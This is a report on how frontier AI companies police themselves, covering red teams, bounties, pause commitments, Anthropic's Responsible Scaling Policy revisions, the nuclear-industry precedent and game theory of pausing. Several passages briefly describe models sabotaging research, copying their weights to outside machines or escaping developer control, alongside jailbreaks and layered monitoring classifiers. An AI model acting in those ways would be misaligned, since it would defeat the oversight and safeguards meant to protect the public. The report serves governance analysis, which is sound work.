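# How AI companies police themselves: red teams, rewards for employee reports, and promises to pause

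## The three tools and where they came from

Frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general AI models, largely police themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and their rivals write their own rules on catastrophic risk, test their models against those rules, and decide whether the results are good enough. This self-regulation operates alongside a small and recent body of law.

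This report covers three ways AI companies police themselves. A red team is a group of people or AI systems assigned to attack a model, its safeguards or the argument that a project is safe. Reporting channels let employees raise concerns, and rewards encourage them to do so. A pause commitment is a company's promise to stop training a model or delay its release until the required safeguards are in place.

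### What counts as a dangerous project

A dangerous project here means a training run, an internal use of a model, or a public release that could lead to mass harm. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by a model and impossible without it. Others set it lower. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) start from dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they consider consistent with California's legal definition. The two most commonly discussed routes to disaster are a model helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction and a model escaping its developer's control.

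METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues against testing AI the way most products are tested, just before sale. Products such as cars and toys are tested then because they mainly endanger the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* focuses on the dangers of models that no customer has used. Thieves may steal a model's weights, the numbers that store everything it has learned. Employees may secretly misuse the model. The model itself may pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside machines. Training is also the hardest step to undo. A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its staff using it, but once the weights exist, somebody can steal them.

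Until a company announces a model, the people best placed to notice a danger are its employees and contractors. A recent example is Anthropic's Mythos, which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), found thousands of unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 a run. That ability mattered to anyone with a computer, but only insiders could measure it before the company released the model.

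### Red teams

Computer-security firms have long used red teams to play the attacker. Miles Brundage and colleagues defined red teaming in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) as a structured effort to find flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system".

One tool is red teaming, in which testers attack the model by trying to get usable instructions for a weapon or find a way around its filters. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a demanding version of this. Before releasing a model with dangerous abilities, the company would have world-class experts spend at least many dozens of hours per topic trying to get help from it with causing a catastrophe, and would release it only if they failed. A weak or hurried team would also fail, so the test's value depends heavily on who the testers are and how long they get.

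The red team's other job is to argue against the project. It looks for flaws in the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use, and may conclude that a training run should not start. People doing this work need access to plans and decision-makers, while testers mainly need access to the model. Companies have promised much less of this work than of testing. In the commitments made at Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies pledged red-teaming of "frontier AI models and systems", which is the tester's job, but none pledged to appoint someone permanently to argue against its own projects.

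### Three kinds of payment

Money for reporting a danger can come from a company to outsiders, from a company to its own staff, or from a government.

A bug bounty is a reward for outsiders who find a flaw in a product. Software firms have used bug bounties for years. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, studied their use for AI in 2023 and estimated that traditional bounties draw roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest in 2022 received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought that no entry had taught OpenAI's researchers anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design.

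An internal bounty is a reward that a company pays its own employees for reporting a danger or a breach of safety policy. It differs from a whistleblower award, which a government pays, usually as a share of the penalty it collects. A whistleblower award therefore depends on someone having broken a law and been fined for it.

These payments also apply at different stages of a project. Bug hunters usually work on products already on sale, although Rethink Priorities sketched a scheme in which vetted hunters would test private systems. Employees may see a training run while it is still under way, so they are the obvious people to reward if the aim is to stop a project early. Yet the founding proposals offered them no money. Brundage and colleagues wanted cash for outsiders, but asked only that employees have safe ways to raise concerns, good information about what the company was building,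 and managers who took concerns seriously.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches of it anonymously, but only by the time its models reached the next level of danger. It also promised to share training techniques on a need-to-know basis. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it means fewer employees can see a whole project.

### The if-then form of a pause

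Companies set out their pause commitments in a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for, limit and make decisions about catastrophic risks. Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) with an example similar to the one below.

A company names a dangerous ability in advance as a capability threshold, such as being able to coach a novice through building a biological weapon, and then tests whether its model has that ability. Nobody can responsibly have novices attempt a real weapon with the model's help, so testers use harmless laboratory tasks or, far more often, written questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier test is unlikely to manage the real task. If the model does well, the company must have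 safeguards that stop even a determined user from getting the advice out of it and make it very unlikely that a terrorist group could obtain the weights. A red team tests the first safeguard by trying to get the advice. If the company cannot provide both safeguards, it must not release the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

A company could train a model past the threshold between two tests. To guard against this, Anthropic planned in 2023 to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods), and also every three months. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger begins. Suppose the tests are set to trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. A model tested just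 below 1 unit would not trigger them, but its next test would come just below 4 units, where it would trigger them before reaching 6.

If a model triggered a warning test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and resume training. If the model was close to the danger threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

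Some frameworks commit a company only to holding back a release, which is a smaller promise than halting development. The difference matters a good deal if METR is right about the risks of unreleased models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" level, and during development for those at "Critical". Amazon promised several times not to deploy a model above its thresholds without safeguards, but it did not promise to stop building one, and some of its wording covers only public release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Amazon a score of 25% on this point.

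Of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

### From a 2020 proposal to a dozen frameworks

Red teams and bounties entered the debate together. Brundage and colleagues were concerned that outsiders could not check AI developers' claims about safety. They singled out four company practices as remedies: third-party audits, red-team exercises, bounties for reports of bias and safety flaws, and the sharing of incidents. They did not include a promise to stop among these four. They also wanted red-teamers from different companies to form a professional community and share what they learned.

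The promise to pause came on 19 September 2023 with the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic credited the underlying idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The company promised to pause whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government's AI summit that autumn, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

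Anthropic's chief executive presented the policy at the summit in November. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) told the governments present that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He hoped companies would compete to improve on each other's policies and that governments would then turn the best parts into testing and auditing regimes with real oversight.

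OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon had frameworks of their own. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and set thresholds beyond which it would regard a risk as intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the company would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy it.

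The signatories also promised internal and external red-teaming, and incentives for third parties who report flaws. They promised no incentives for employees who report danger, and the text mentions insiders only as people who might steal the model weights.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, and the number was still twelve in December. Zhang and colleagues point out that the other eight signatories had not kept their word. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* does list documents from two of those eight, a summary of existing governance practices from IBM and a framework from Samsung for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now trading as Z.ai) still had no full framework in mid-2026.

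### What teeth would be

A voluntary rule can bind the company that accepts it. Brundage and colleagues gave an example from telecommunications, where a European standards body sets norms that they said have real "teeth". A company whose patent is essential to a standard must license it on fair and reasonable terms. If it refuses, it may face both a breach of contract claim and a competition case.

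Four features make a rule of that sort effective, and they can also be used to test AI companies' promises. The rule must state a duty clearly enough that people can tell whether a company has broken it. Someone other than the company must judge, and a breach must carry a penalty. The company must also have no easy way to rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient. The patent rule does well on all four, since the patent holder owes its duty to other firms, a court decides, and the holder cannot change the terms alone.

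The first RSP stated the duty to pause unusually plainly for a corporate document. It was weaker on who would judge whether a pause was needed. Anthropic's staff would run the tests and decide whether an alarm was false. A Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, reported each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. This gave some distance from management, but far less than an independent judge would. Anthropic set no penalty for breaking the policy.

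Changes needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Trust, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. These requirements made changes harder, but they were all part of the company's own governance. METR's *Published company policies* has nine versions of the RSP, from September 2023 to version 3.4 in 2026.

Most of those revisions were small, but one exception became much broader. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent global catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that the second version allowed this if a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause.

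Other companies' frameworks have similar gaps. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2026 that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits, or didn't make clear who decides.

Since January 2026, large AI developers in California have had to publish a safety framework and follow it, with civil penalties of up to $1 million for violations. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. A company can now be fined for breaking its framework, although it still writes the framework itself.

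## The view that companies can police themselves

A company that writes its own safety rules has a conflict of interest. Most defenders of self-regulation accept this, and few want it to be permanent. Dario Amodei offered Anthropic's policy to governments as a prototype for regulation. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett wants AI companies to adopt the oversight methods of banks and other large firms, but adds that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary. Defenders claim that good company rules reduce risk in the meantime and do some jobs better than a law could.

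Nobody knows a new model as well as the people who built it, and few people elsewhere have the skills to check their work. Other complex industries have the same problem. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, observed that governments struggle to hire enough experts because they cannot match private salaries. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, notes that outside auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive research with them, and that an audit usually captures a single moment.

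Company rules can also keep up with the technology more easily than statutes can. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold a year and that a major model appears about every 110 days. Anthropic revised its policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025.

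Anthropic also argues that if a company publicly promises not to launch a model without certain safeguards, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to help fund and build those safeguards, because missing ones will delay it. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function". It calls the competition over safety policies that Amodei hoped to start a "race to the top".

### How Anthropic's policy was meant to work

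The RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic was still operating under ASL-2 in late 2024. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It required stronger protection against misuse and theft. The promise to pause applied if a model needed ASL-3 before these safeguards were ready.

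In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic acknowledged that reaching the higher levels might take research breakthroughs. It suggested that ASL-4 might require examining a model's internal workings to show that the model was unlikely to do something catastrophic, which nobody knew how to do at the time. The company left ASL-4 unwritten and promised to finish it before reaching ASL-3. In February 2026, nine months after the ASL-3 safeguards went live, Anthropic described the higher levels as still largely undefined, so its promise to halt depended, for the most dangerous models, on a standard that mostly did not exist.

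The Responsible Scaling Officer's reports and the board's say over any policy change were meant to keep the promise from depending on whichever team wanted to launch.

By October 2024, when version 2.0 took effect, ASL-3 consisted of a standard for deploying models and another for securing them. Anthropic published a non-binding plan for meeting both. The deployment plan had four layers:

- Controls on access would vary with the type of user.
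- Classifiers, which are AI filters, would read requests and answers as they appeared and block dangerous ones.
- A cheap model would scan conversations afterwards and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model.
- Staff would respond quickly to new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

Several people would have to authorise access to the model weights, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

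Anthropic also disclosed where it had not followed the first version of its policy exactly. It completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for, and Anthropic said its methods could not predict that margin with confidence. It judged that each of these lapses posed at most a minimal risk.

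No law required this disclosure, and it counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. The change may well have improved the tests. It also shows the drawback of rules that a company can change quickly, since a company that breaks one can then loosen it.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. It also split the threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. But in May, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard by excluding more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. The policy had previously made an explicit exception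 only for highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the basic promise.

### What its defenders credit it with

Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards that same month as a precaution. It had no proof that its models could help an amateur make a weapon, but it could no longer convincingly rule this out.

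Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes. It says that having to meet the deployment standard led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers, and that the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Such filters need cooperation across much of a company. Researchers have to build them, engineers have to fit them into the product without slowing it down, and somebody has to deal with customers whose harmless requests get blocked. A public rule gives all these people the same goal, so the safety team doesn't have to persuade each department separately.

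The classifiers are the best evidence for the forcing-function argument, although the account comes from Anthropic itself. Nobody can know what the company would have built without the policy, since any AI company has some reason to stop its product from helping terrorists. The security safeguards are weaker evidence, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard just as it was taking effect. ASL-3 was also achievable, whereas Anthropic later concluded that one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone, and in 2026 it dropped the promise to halt.

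Defenders also point out that other companies have followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its announcement, and that some companies have since added similar filters for biological weapons. More companies released frameworks around the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford listed new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates.

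Anthropic's example probably helped, but these five companies were also working to the deadline they had accepted at Seoul. Their timing suggests that governments contributed a good deal to the "race to the top". The California and New York laws came later, as Anthropic had hoped.

### Three lines of defence

Under the RSP, much depended on the integrity of a few senior people. Schuett's proposals would divide risk management among groups with different bosses. They draw on the "three lines of defence", a model that became popular in finance and elsewhere after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Schuett adapts it to an AI company roughly as follows.

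| Line | Who belongs to it | What it does | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, under an executive such as the chief technology officer | Builds the models and manages the risks they create | Senior management and the board |
| Second | Risk, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the risk process | Advises the first line, monitors it and challenges its decisions | The chief executive and the board's risk committee |
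| Third | Internal audit, under a chief audit executive | Checks the work of the other two lines, independently of management | The board directly, usually through its audit committee |

Suppose researchers test a model and conclude that it cannot help a novice build a weapon. They belong to the first line, and may be the same people who are trying to finish the model. People in the second line check whether the researchers tested for the right dangers and tried hard enough. Internal auditors then examine whether the board should trust the whole process. They might sit in on meetings about the results, interview staff and read the documents.

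Schuett thinks promises to pause make this work more necessary. A pause would be extremely expensive, which gives everyone involved a strong reason to decide that the safeguards are good enough. They might follow a framework superficially, and the board might never find out, because part-time directors get most of their information from the executives they supervise. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, its members reportedly felt he had withheld important information. The case shows how much can depend on what a board knows, though Schuett does not claim that internal auditors would have changed the outcome. Auditors could also take reports from worried employees.

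Internal audit has weaknesses too. It can delay decisions, senior managers often find informal ways to influence it, and few people understand both auditing and AI. There is also little evidence that the three lines work. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisations used the model, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Researchers have studied internal audit itself more closely. One survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, which is encouraging, although their perceptions may not match the actual change in risk.

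AI companies have been slow to adopt internal audit. In 2022, Schuett found that most big technology companies had internal audit teams, though these often neglected AI's risks to society, and that smaller AI labs usually had none. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues described plenty of outside testing of particular models but little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies followed their own frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to assign responsibility for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate, but lets them choose who does this.

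This gap is odd, because audits of governance are relatively cheap. Such an audit examines, for example, who can approve a release or override an objection. Gomez and colleagues rate it less costly and less disruptive than an audit of a model, and its findings stay valid for longer. Tests of a model go out of date quickly as people discover new jailbreaks.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power is the best example of an industry policing itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies running nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons from nuclear power and aviation for AI industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, and concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can play an important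 part in governing AI.

INPO's inspections are demanding. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission's study, a team of about 20 people visited each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. The team included engineers on loan from other companies, and spent two weeks on site and several more weeks on preparation and analysis. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from one (the best) to five. A chief executive whose site got a four had to explain it on the spot. A five meant a shutdown, though no site had received that grade since the late 1980s.

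Bad grades embarrassed companies and also cost them money, because sites with top ratings paid lower insurance premiums. The industry's insurer would quickly have considered dropping any company that left INPO. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to close plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems.

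Its most famous case was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984, INPO's inspectors reported widespread problems there, including employees sleeping on the job. The plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little to fix them. INPO's concerns prompted the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to shut the plant down. When the company submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

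The industry's safety record improved greatly over the following decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. The Deepwater Horizon commission gave INPO part of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has complained that some inspections were not sceptical enough and that INPO depends on the industry for money. Still, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" in an interview for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026).

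The comparison with AI is weaker in two respects. First, nuclear companies share the cost of one another's accidents, which gives each a strong reason to care how the others run their plants. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every reactor owner in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with four reactors could therefore owe about $632 million for an accident at another company's plant.

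AI companies have no comparable arrangement. If an OpenAI model caused a disaster, Anthropic would not have to pay for it and might gain customers. A serious accident could bring harsh regulation on the whole industry, so the companies have some interest in one another's safety, but a much less direct one.

INPO also had a regulator behind it. INPO could embarrass Philadelphia Electric, but the NRC had the legal power to close the plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought this backing essential and warned against self-policing without it. In 2004, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set up a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed". American AI companies do not need a licence to train a model, so an AI version of INPO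 would have no equivalent of the NRC behind it.

The commission wanted the oil industry to create its own version of INPO, but expected difficulties because oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear plants, worried about antitrust claims, and did not want inspectors from rival firms to see their secrets. In this last respect, AI companies look more like oil companies than nuclear ones. An AI version of INPO might send OpenAI engineers to spend two weeks inside Anthropic, where they would see the research most valuable to their own employer.

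Even INPO is now having trouble recruiting. Camacho reports that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. Many of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and a former NRC official said they were more likely to see INPO as red tape. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often. Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which INPO helped create.

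## The view that no company can pause alone

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its main reason was that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a scenario in which one developer pauses to build safeguards while others keep training and releasing models with weak ones. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and the careful one would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

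Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. His 2024 paper on if-then commitments had already suggested escape clauses for companies whose rivals ignored such rules, and by 2026 he thought that promising to pause alone had never been a good idea. He also doubted that such a pause would warn others of the danger. He argued that, in the political climate of the time, a company that stopped by itself would look deluded, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire people.

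Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, are more hopeful. They think a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have spurred others to act. Both views are predictions about how politicians and competitors would react, and there was little experience to base them on.

Anthropic's argument also depends on a careful company being able to stay careful while it keeps up with its rivals. If it has to match their speed to keep its influence, it may take many of the same risks.

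### The pause as a game

A simple game shows why a company might not pause even if it would prefer that everyone did. Companies A and B each decide whether to pause. The numbers measure how well each company does, counting both its business and the risk of a catastrophe.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

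If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in either case, and so does B. So both continue and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An unenforced promise to pause is little use here, because each company gains by breaking it.

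Suppose instead that going on alone is worth only 2, perhaps because a company that races ahead with an unsafe model is likely to suffer from the accident itself. If B pauses, A does better by pausing too, since 3 is more than 2. If B continues, A still does better by continuing. This is an assurance game, in which either a joint pause or a race can hold. With these numbers, A should pause only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause. Outside inspectors could help a lot by giving each company that confidence. They would not be enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where A would continue even if it knew B had paused.

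A penalty for continuing can solve the prisoner's dilemma. If the penalty is more than 1, a company gets less than 3 by continuing alone and less than 0 if both continue, so it does better to pause whatever the other company does. But the penalty must apply to both companies. If A faces a penalty of 1.5 and B, in another country, faces none, A will pause and get 0 while B continues and gets 4.

Anthropic's reasons for dropping its promise fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would like a joint pause. Karnofsky thought the real situation was worse. He believed that some companies close behind the leaders did not want a joint pause and would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Such a company would not join a voluntary agreement, though a large enough penalty might stop it.

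People who want AI development to stop tend to see much less benefit in continuing while others pause. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver gains nothing by getting ahead of the other cars.

Nobody knows the payoffs, and they may depend on the type of danger. If a model helps a terrorist build a weapon, most of the victims will have no connection to the company that made it, whereas a developer is among the first at risk if its model escapes its control. Two companies could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over weapons and an assurance game over loss of control.

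### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Uncertain evidence was also a problem. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a capability threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one, and a company that is unsure about its own model has a weak case for asking its rivals to stop. For example, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution because it was unsure about biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not settle how high the risk was, so Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

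Anthropic also said that governments had shifted their attention to competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had gained little support at the federal level in the United States.

The safeguards for more capable models also seemed impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined security levels for protecting model weights, the highest of which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers that level "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the requirements for its own higher levels easy enough to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

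Williams and Freund point out that the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. Any if-then promise has this serious weakness when the company making it also runs the tests, because the promise can make the company's own account of the risk less honest.

### What version 3 requires

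Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both for each threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| What AI systems could do | What Anthropic plans to do | What every frontier developer should be able to argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
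| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these types | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat | The same is true of well-funded, well-staffed groups |
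| Sabotage important work in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Describe the models' abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them, in its Risk Reports | The AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
| Replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, and publish an externally reviewed Risk Report | Users, thieves, company insiders and the models themselves are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

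The last row has the widest gap. Anthropic thinks a developer at that stage should be able to stop even its own chief executive from misusing its models, and should protect the models' weights from most state-backed thieves. But Anthropic itself promises projects and reports that may or may not achieve this. It says third parties would ideally decide whether each developer's safety argument was good enough.

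Anthropic sets out its projects in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it intends to be ambitious but achievable. One goal is for its own red-teaming to be better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic publishes its progress and says it will try not to lower goals just because it cannot reach them.

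By 2 April, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

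The other main addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those already covered. Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if that model adds little to the risk from rivals' models.

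Arguments based on this added risk, known as marginal risk, are easy to abuse. If a terrorist can already get the same help from two other models, a third may make little difference. But all three companies can say this about their own models, and the total danger may still be high.

Anthropic therefore has a stricter procedure for such cases. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. If the company relies on marginal risk when danger across the industry is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

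The later revisions were smaller. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it gave significant help towards weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Now it must be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. Version 3.4 changed who receives unredacted Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance were to receive them. Now Anthropic promises them to at least 200 employees, and other staff with that clearance get a minimally redacted version. The change protects secrets, but fewer insiders can check the whole argument.

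### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which the state of the competition would change what Anthropic does. In two of them, Anthropic would be required to delay.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Such a model could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. The company will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
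- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good overall.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could match it at a similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

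None of these rules requires Anthropic to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which was the situation it originally worried about. The rule about careful competitors is a reasonable way to play an assurance game, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards, which the company could weaken if its rivals did not keep up. Anthropic now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows how careful the rivals are, the policy therefore favours going on, where it used to favour stopping.

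### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. They thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and then used its escape clause, it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They preferred a company that was open about its limits to one with a promise it would not keep.

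The temptation remains, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead on grounds of marginal risk. But it now has to make that argument publicly and get the board and the Trust to agree, which should make a bad argument less likely to succeed.

Williams and Freund also welcomed the greater openness. They said no other frontier AI company explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way, and that the reports cover some models the public cannot use. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitment to stronger ones in future, including the security needed to stop state-backed hackers.

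Williams and Freund are mainly concerned that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted a great deal of attention and perhaps intervention by regulators, but admitting to an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report while defending the release probably would not. They worry less about this than some others do, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Some people felt misled about how binding the promise had been.

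They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return. Anthropic could have made further promises with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its Roadmap goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of capability. These are good suggestions because neither depends on what competitors do.

If no company can safely stop alone, governments have to make them all stop, and Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to bring this about than its own argument required. Amodei went further in June 2026, calling for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and a government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe one.

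### Attempts to slow down together

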